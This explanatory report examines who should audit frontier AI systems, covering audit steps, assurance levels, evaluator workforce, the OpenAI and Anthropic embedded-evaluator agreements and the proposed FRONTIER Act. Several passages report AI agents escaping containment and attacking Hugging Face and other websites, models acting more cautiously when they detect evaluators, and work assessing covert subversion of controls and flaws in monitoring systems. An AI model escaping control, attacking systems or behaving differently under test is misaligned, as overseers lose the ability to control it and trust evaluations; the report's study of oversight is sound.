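# Who should audit frontier AI systems: paid, volunteer, randomly selected and compelled reviewers

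## What an audit of a frontier AI system requires of the people who do it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that performs at or within about a year of the best available level. A few companies build these systems and do most of the safety testing on them. In an audit, people from outside the developer use non-public information to check its safety and security claims, and the practices behind them, against stated criteria.

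Who should do these audits is unsettled. They could be specialists working under an agreement with the company, or inspectors whom a public body licenses, assigns or employs. They could be contractors, volunteers, or bounty hunters paid only for confirmed findings. A lottery could pick them, or the law could require them to serve, as it does jurors. The question drew wider attention in 2026, when AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, and California's governor signed two laws on the organisations that would do it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

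### Evaluation, audit and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what such an audit involves. It counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This excludes self-driving cars, however well they drive, because they do only one thing. The threshold rises as the best systems improve, so a company can fall below it if its own systems don't improve. Regulators tend to prefer cruder measures such as computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer.

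An evaluation is any test or analysis of what a system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the evaluator typically gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Anyone with an account can run a simple evaluation. An audit usually contains evaluations, but the auditor also reads internal material and verifies specific claims, such as how much computing power the company reported using. Many reviewers may work on one audit, and the auditor is the person or organisation that takes responsibility for its conclusion.

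Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company rather than one model, which greatly widens the range of people an audit needs. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which a true finding about one part leads to a false belief about the whole. An auditor might establish that the public chatbot is well guarded but miss an internal research model with wider permissions. Or the public interface might be secure while the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy) sit on a poorly protected server. To avoid such errors, auditors have to examine the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, and a machine-learning researcher may have no training in either.

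How much an audit can establish depends on the auditors' time and access, and Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by these. At level 1 (limited assurance), a single organisation or small team spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system through its programming interface, sees a few internal documents, and takes most of what the company says on trust. At level 2 (moderate), accredited evaluators spend months reproducing some of the company's own tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 (high) is a multi-year engagement in which auditors have full access to every model and authority to examine any process, and someone other than the company has to pay them. Level 4 (very high) adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks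 and unannounced inspections, enough to satisfy a rival government that suspects cheating. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 immediately achievable.

### One audit, from scoping to report

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and that staff followed the company's safety rules before release. The auditor and the company first agree in a contract which risks and systems the audit will cover. The auditor records anything excluded and the reason, including any refusal of access. Setting the scope takes someone who knows AI companies well enough to ask about systems that nobody has mentioned. If the scope is narrow, a company can technically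 keep a promise while the real risk lies outside the audit's scope, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen the audit midway.

Auditors also have to review the design of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier systems, lists as typical problems whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or general microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or a knack for puzzles. Some tests are so easy that they give no warning, and others are so hard that they miss dangers already within reach. Judging a biology test takes a biologist who understands measurement, or a measurement specialist working with a biologist. The designer should also write down the metrics and the criteria for success before seeing any results, which requires little besides discipline.

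Running the tests is engineering work, and much of it is tedious. Brundage and colleagues describe tight query limits, interface faults that appear only after hours of running, and model updates that invalidate earlier results mid-evaluation. Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, since a clumsy prompt can make a capable system look harmless. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, depends heavily on the tester's skill.

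Newer models make all this harder. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave a model the same tasks and changed only the identity they presented to it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by the journalist Krywko, reports that the model tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but testers now have to hide the signs of a test as well as write a good one. They may also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In four days, only people who have already built their tests can do much.

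Auditors also have to find out whether the company followed its rules. The evidence is in release checklists, escalation logs, meeting notes, incident reports and records of how the company allocated computing power. Auditors read these as an accountant or a fraud investigator would, matching dates, sampling entries and comparing the public version of a document with the private one. Documents alone are not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

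Interviews show how staff make decisions in practice, which may differ from written policy. Brundage and colleagues recount an example from aviation. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, relying on employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Asking employees about such pressure doesn't require knowledge of aircraft engineering.

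The auditor then has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claim. The Frontier Model Forum names common faults in safety arguments: treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, citing only favourable results, arguing in a circle, and assuming that attackers will overlook simple tricks. In the weapons example, even if the model failed every test, the claim may lack support because all the tests assumed a user with no laboratory training. Judging this takes domain knowledge, experience with structured safety arguments, and enough independence to tell a company that its reasoning is bad.

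Before publication, the company can correct factual errors, and the auditor records its objections but does not let it rewrite the conclusions. The finished report gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommended repairs, ideally in a full version for the board and a shorter one for the public. It should be clearly written and candid about the reviewers, though such candour has been rare. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 for how fully each disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for the evaluation's scope and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Twelve reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, and three about their background. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality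 of the work, and developers wrote many of the reports themselves. Practice has probably improved a little since, because AEF-1 includes questions about conflicts of interest.

### Which steps need rare expertise

Few people can design tests for biological or cyber dangers, elicit a model's full ability, invent new attacks or judge a technical safety argument, because these tasks require a rare combination of skills. There are plenty of biologists and programmers, but few people can tell what a model's score on a laboratory-protocol test implies about what a real attacker could do.

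A careful outsider could do a good part of the rest. Comparing a release checklist with the launch date, pulling random log entries and checking that a public summary matches the full report mostly take patience. Re-running a developer's test is a borderline case. The Frontier Model Forum wants technical proficiency and domain expertise even for this, with some reason, because small changes in wording or settings can shift a result. But if the prompts, scoring rules and right model version are all available, any competent programmer could probably re-run the test, and a specialist would need to step in if the result differed.

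Brundage and colleagues allow for this division of labour. They would let people without accreditation take limited roles, such as technical analysis, and they see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large pool of talent. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and be responsible for the whole audit. Chiodo is stricter. He argues that the audit team must mirror the development team role for role, and that nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. The two views are closer than they sound, because his requirement applies to the team as a whole. It rules out an audit staffed only by generalists but could allow generalists to work beside specialists.

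An audit also needs specialists in fields other than weapons and hacking. In guidelines for policymakers described by Jefferson Public Radio, Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues include experts in privacy, mental health, biased outputs and physical safety. They would also have auditors examine the incentives inside AI companies. Psychologists and organisational researchers are much easier to find than people who can probe a model's internals.

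Auditors also need to be trusted, however skilled they are. Test questions and answer keys in biosecurity can be dangerous to publish, and model weights are worth stealing, so the company and a government might both refuse access to an outsider who could do the work.

### Four choices about staffing

Any arrangement for filling these roles involves four choices: who selects the reviewer, who pays, who employs the reviewer, and whether the reviewer may decline. Each can be made separately, though people tend to group them under the word "independent". After OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI development, OpenAI enlisted two employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a contractor to write a post-mortem. METR said that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping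 into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI therefore selected the reviewers without paying METR, which was free to refuse. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who will work inside Anthropic. Jury service differs from these arrangements in nearly every respect, since a court selects jurors by lot, the state pays them a little, and refusing without an excuse is an offence.

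In an auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. One alternative is a pooled fund. Several companies or the state put money into the fund, and a body that the audited company does not control uses it to pay the auditors.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists the main proposals: independent audits of particular uses, verification organisations that certify models, a single testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside teams embedded in the companies. These categories don't specify whether a reviewer may refuse an audit. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor's fees are small compared with its potential liability, so it may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where outside review is most valuable. They propose carefully limited legal protection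 for auditors who act in good faith.

Compelling a company to undergo an audit is different from compelling a person to carry one out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was talking about the power that companies hold over evaluators when he told NPR that outside evaluation needs legal mandates. A mandate on companies creates demand for auditors but does not by itself supply any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has this problem. Companies that sign it must undergo independent outside evaluation, but, as Brundage and colleagues note, only so far as they can find qualified assessors. A duty on individuals, like jury service, would increase the supply directly, but it would put unwilling people to work on a difficult task.

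A public body could select auditors at random in two ways. It could draw from a list of qualified firms, all able to do the work, so that the company being audited can't pick a friendly one. This requires enough qualified firms to make a lottery worthwhile. Or it could draw ordinary citizens, as for a jury, in the hope of getting judgement that the industry has not shaped. Citizens bring different abilities from experts, so good results from a lottery among experts are weak evidence for a lottery among the public.

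### The size of the workforce

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people likely worked full time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported over 100 technical staff, more than the other two combined, and £66 million in annual funding.

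Since then, funding seems to have grown faster than headcount, at least at METR. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but in October CNBC reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round, but it builds benchmarks of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, which is only partly audit work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verification organisations, told NPR in September that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. There seems to be no newer count of the people who work at them, so the best estimate is still a few hundred, perhaps somewhat more.

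The total also depends on who counts as an auditor. Conventional security auditing is a mature trade, and some leading AI developers already hire security firms to test their networks and certify their controls. Large consultancies are now entering AI evaluation too. Both kinds of firm could add people quickly, though many of them would have to learn the AI-specific part of the job. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could likely cover the lower assurance levels broadly if it drew on existing talent outside the specialist organisations. The field could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest levels at once.

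## Specialists working under agreement with the companies

Specialist organisations have done most outside testing of frontier systems so far under agreements with the developers. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to examine how the model handled long-running autonomous work, deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments. In 2026 companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems.

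The case for these agreements is mostly practical. Most of the few hundred people who can design a good test of biological risk, or tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, already work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research or for government institutes. Under a contract, they can start immediately, without new legislation.

Specialists working under agreement can investigate quickly, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI's agents began their attack on 11 July 2026. By the evening of 29 July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, were on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No legislature could have set up an inspectorate that quickly, and a new inspectorate would have had to hire many of the staff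 able to read the evidence from organisations like these.

Contracts also let a company admit outsiders without losing control of its secrets. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents internally. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Few companies would give a volunteer or a randomly chosen citizen this kind of access to a security system, which is understandable.

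Embedded evaluators can also start earlier. Until recently, companies called in outside reviewers only after training, close to release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A test of the finished product may miss a problem that arose in training or internal use. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down, says that an outsider without the training data can't tell whether a developer trained its model to do well on a shutdown test. Many researchers, including Apollo's, also believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can check that, and Apollo would be supplying the observers, but the argument for seeing the training data doesn't depend on it.

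A company that has chosen to cooperate may also hand over more than it first agreed to. METR's investigators had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions from their first report and once to give them a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. METR believes this greatly strengthened the report. A company answering a legal demand might have supplied only what the demand listed.

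### Safeguards in the contract

An evaluator under contract has a reason to please the client. Brundage et al. and the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators behind the AEF-1 standard, propose safeguards against this. Most of these concern the contract: pay that doesn't depend on the result, disclosure of the relationship, and standard terms.

If the fee is the same whether the company passes or fails, the auditor gains nothing directly from a favourable finding, though it may still hope for repeat business. Disclosing how the auditor was chosen and paid lets readers allow for that, but the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored gave almost no such information. Standard terms address evaluators' weak bargaining position. When each evaluator negotiates alone, a company can hire whichever one accepts the narrowest access and the widest redaction rights.

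More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for somewhat more in a public letter of 18 September 2026. They wanted embedded evaluators to accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, not to be owned or governed by frontier companies, and to have no other significant commercial business with those companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

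### A ceiling on income from one client

Another safeguard limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from any single client. This limit can be hard to meet in a field with so few customers. Under a 10% ceiling, an auditor needs at least ten clients, and ten are enough only if they all pay the same amount. If one of *n* clients pays twice as much as each of the others, its share is 2/(*n* + 1), so the auditor needs at least 19 clients.

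There probably aren't ten frontier developers available as clients. In the United States, perhaps five companies build general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some Chinese developers may also qualify, but they seem unlikely to open their internal systems to an American or British evaluator. An auditor funded entirely by equal fees from the five American companies would get 20% of its income from each, twice the 10% ceiling.

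The auditor could still comply by earning money elsewhere. Suppose each of the five companies pays a fee *f* and the auditor has other income *R*. Each company's share of the auditor's income is *f*/(5*f* + *R*), which falls to 10% only when *R* reaches 5*f*. At least half of the auditor's income would then have to come from outside the frontier companies, through grants, government contracts, or work for customers such as banks and hospitals that use AI. Serving those customers would take up staff time, which specialist evaluators are short of.

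Adding auditors doesn't help, because each one still needs ten clients, although auditors can share clients. A large consultancy can easily stay under the ceiling, because even a very big AI contract is a small part of its revenue. A strict 10% rule would therefore tend to move work from the small organisations with the rarest skills to general firms. A ceiling that started higher and fell as the market grew would make more sense. It would still limit only dependence on fees, and evaluators depend on the companies for other things too.

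### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

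The agreement with Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Their subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers' intentions, and they will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
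- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

In the first stage, OpenAI is to provide selected models, some unreleased, along with checkpoints (snapshots of a model partway through training), relevant training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour. It will also supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. These terms come from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

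Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

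METR will look for misaligned behaviour, roughly behaviour that the developer did not intend and would not want, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts and OpenAI's monitoring logs. The companies have reached a preliminary agreement on the second part of METR's work, another test of OpenAI's monitoring following the summer trial.

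Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, and according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* it will also test models' readiness for release in 2027. Goodfire's researchers will help to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point, because helping to debug a training run is a useful way to improve the product but isn't an audit as this report uses the word. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values being a separate company.

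Much less is public about payment. Neither ITPro nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports any fees under the four agreements. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms offered outside testers either cash or subsidised use of its models, and neither depended on the results. METR's policy is to refuse payment from the companies it assesses but accept free credits for running their models.

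### Who decides what the public can read

None of the reported terms lets an outside arbiter settle a dispute over publication. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and say how this limits its conclusions.

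The evaluator's main recourse is to tell readers that something is missing. This can embarrass a company, but the public cannot judge whether the missing item was trivial or alarming. Still, some of the terms that evaluators accepted earlier that year were worse.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a risk assessment covering several developers. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants then approved what non-public information it could disclose. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI had the right to redact anything else that wasn't public. METR kept the right to state at the top of the report whether there were important redactions it had not been able to describe, and it stated that there were none. METR's private version included more than 100 verbatim extracts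 from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

The summer monitoring trial had stricter terms. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Both groups expected more transparency next time, according to CNA.

Over these four exercises, three of them with OpenAI, evaluators gained the right to reveal a redaction, lost it and then regained it. This is a good argument for standard terms. If a report doesn't mention redactions, readers currently have to find out which contract the evaluator signed before they can conclude anything from that.

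### Anthropic and Accenture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to embed independent evaluators in the company. Six days later Anthropic announced that the first would come from Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's". They should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, talk directly to staff and report incidents.

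Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field's capacity for such work, so the sum isn't a fee that Anthropic pays for audits. Accenture also plans to work with other developers, and Anthropic with other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work because, it says, the work is important and urgent. In the long term it wants pooled or government funding, a position The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. Anthropic has also been talking to METR and other non-profits that plan to pilot parts of embedded evaluation with their own funds.

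Paying directly was probably the only way to begin within a week, since no pooled fund existed. But nothing obliges Anthropic to switch later to the pooled funding it prefers, and it has not set a date for doing so. Once a company has a working relationship with an evaluator it pays, it has less reason to help build a fund that might send it a different one. Researchers have tested in other industries whether the source of the money changes what auditors report, and a later section describes their experiments.

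Besides receiving the evaluation fee, Accenture is Anthropic's commercial partner. Anthropic promotes their joint services to banks, health companies and governments that want to use its Claude models. By the standard of the researchers' letter, published on the same day as the deal, this business looks disqualifying if it is significant. Accenture easily passes the 10% test but seems to fail this one. Anthropic presents the partnership as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge is useful for testing how a deployed model behaves in an office, but it is less obviously relevant to detecting deception in an unreleased research model. In that work, Accenture would also be judging a product it helps to sell.

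### The gap between the promise and the access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

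Access to employees matters because an auditor can only request documents that it knows or suspects exist. Von Arx argues that employees show outsiders their blind spots. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring tool was off for a week, and the auditor could then ask for that week's logs. If OpenAI must join the conversation first, the engineer might not mention the tool. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo itself holds that a truly independent assessment needs the same access an employee has, including to data and records that a developer might prefer to hide.

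OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list, and there is a process for getting formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

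Both descriptions can be accurate. Unreleased checkpoints and training records are deep access compared with earlier testing, when a team might have had a few days with a nearly finished model, but they are still far less than an employee sees. OpenAI had to invent its terms because there were no standards, but that doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than those Altman had promised two months before. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out Altman's pledge, which he reads as a sign of retreat from the stronger commitment. He also thinks people should be glad of the programme, because credible partners are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission.

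The November programme involves far more work than the Hugging Face investigation or the monitoring trial. Apollo's pilot alone comes to 24 person-months. The Hugging Face investigation took three people six days on site, or 18 person-days, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR said were often unreliable. The monitoring trial took two people 16 working days, fewer than the 20 that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum. The pilot's length and use of internal records suggest level 2 in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, for one kind of risk. It could not reach level 3, because Apollo sees only the models and records that OpenAI has agreed to show.

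Anthropic's promise sounds closer to what the critics want, but the comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI. Anthropic announced a general level of access and said many details were still being worked out, while Apollo could publish specific restrictions because it had a specific contract. When Faculty's terms are equally public, readers will be able to see whether its evaluators can read Anthropic's internal messages and speak to any employee who wants to talk.

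### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts.

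Both explanations could be true. An employee who gives an evaluator something outside the agreed scope may break a confidentiality policy by doing so, and the dispute is then about whether the policy should apply to evaluators as it does to everyone else. The violations may also have had nothing to do with evaluators, or the company may have used a minor one as a pretext. The public statements don't show which of these happened.

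The dismissals may affect audits regardless of the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He has a stake in the matter and is reporting other people's fears. But an embedded evaluator relies on staff who volunteer information, and after the dismissals a cautious employee would probably stay silent unless the rules on talking to evaluators were very clear. OpenAI's list of approved contacts makes the rules clearer for the people on it, but it does little for an employee who is not on the list and has seen something wrong.

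Korbak took the November terms as confirmation of his fears. According to Boise State Public Radio, he wrote that embedded auditing can work only if auditors see what an employee sees, and not if the company brings them in for one defined task. He said that Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to drop the promise quietly. A contract can reduce the problem by allowing employees to speak to the evaluator within the audit's scope and barring the company from punishing them for it. Without such a clause, employees take a risk each time they speak to the evaluator, who risks very little.

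### Dependence without payment

Critics of the whole approach argue that an evaluator who needs a company's permission to work can't be independent of it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, questioned in comments to CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly said that evaluators who rely on the big AI companies for revenue have an incentive to start rubber-stamping.

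METR is a useful test of this argument because it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. During the Hugging Face investigation, however, it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the entire cost of a level 1 audit, so an unpaid investigation can still involve a substantial subsidy. METR has funding commitments of around $71 million and could presumably have paid for the models itself, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and the unusually high usage limits that let METR analyse them quickly.

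METR had refused OpenAI's money, but it reported that its need for the company's goodwill had affected how it wrote. In a footnote to the report, it said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also went beyond correcting facts in response to OpenAI's comments, changing the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it hid a major finding.

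The scope probably matters more than the tone. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR answered seven specific questions about that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. A reader could learn a lot about what the agents did during one week in July but little about how well the company had managed them.

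Evaluators that refuse company money also face doubts about their loyalty. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR's funding policy addresses only part of this criticism, because it covers companies and their executives but not investors or ordinary employees. A later section covers shareholdings and people who move between evaluators and developers.

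One reply to the critics is that an evaluator that only praised the companies would soon be worthless to them, because they want a credible name on the report. Another is that excluding a well-known evaluator after a critical report would look bad, which OpenAI had reason to avoid in late 2026, amid a state lawsuit and intense press attention. The monitoring trial offers some support for these replies. METR and Redwood reported real flaws in OpenAI's system, and within a month OpenAI had signed METR up for more work.

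These pressures are strongest while the public is watching, and a company can respond to criticism by offering an auditor a narrower scope the next time instead of excluding it. An auditor can become less dependent on any one company's fees by finding more clients, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's internal systems. A contract lasting several years that the company could not cancel or narrow after an unwelcome report would reduce this dependence, as would a law requiring the company to admit an auditor.

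## Auditors licensed, assigned or employed by public bodies

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one or keep the audit narrow. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to limit that control. A government could license auditors and let companies hire only approved ones, a common fund could choose and pay the auditor, or the state could employ auditors itself. By December 2026, licensing had advanced furthest in law, although it leaves the company with the most control.

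### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Fathom, a non-profit headed by Andrew Freedman, wants governments to set the result AI companies must achieve and to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether they do. The IVOs would compete with one another, and each could choose and improve its own tests. In a Fathom statement, Freedman argues that legislators shouldn't try to write perfect rules and freeze them, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports licensing for much the same reason.

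The most detailed attempt to put this into law is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed it. That auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

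A company can pass the first kind of audit by following its own framework, even if the framework is weak. To satisfy an IVO, it would have to show that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Estimating that risk takes technical skill, but deciding how much benefit would justify it is partly a moral judgement, and an IVO's technical qualifications don't make it better at moral judgement than other people.

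A licence applicant would submit its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and a plan for keeping its methods current. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, seriously departed from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer did not make.

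This last rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, since a lenient one could lose its whole business. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient IVO might collect fees for years before anything exposed it, so someone has to look for bad work before a disaster happens. The bill would allow but not require the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which amounts to a back-check, a repeat inspection by someone else.

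Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This restriction would remove the fear of liability that might lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems. It also goes well beyond the limited protection for good-faith work that Brundage and colleagues propose, because it would protect even an IVO that was careless. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and under this bill that accountability would depend almost entirely on the licence.

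The bill is much stronger on access and publication than the contracts that OpenAI signed in November. An IVO could see unredacted records and question staff, subject to reasonable security rules, and would have to describe any material limit on its access. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would review it, whereas Apollo's contract with OpenAI gives no third party that role.

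The developer would still choose its IVO. Under the bill, neither the developer nor its annual compliance auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The bill has no matching clause about who pays an IVO or how, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The developer would presumably pay, and it could replace a strict IVO with another licensed one.

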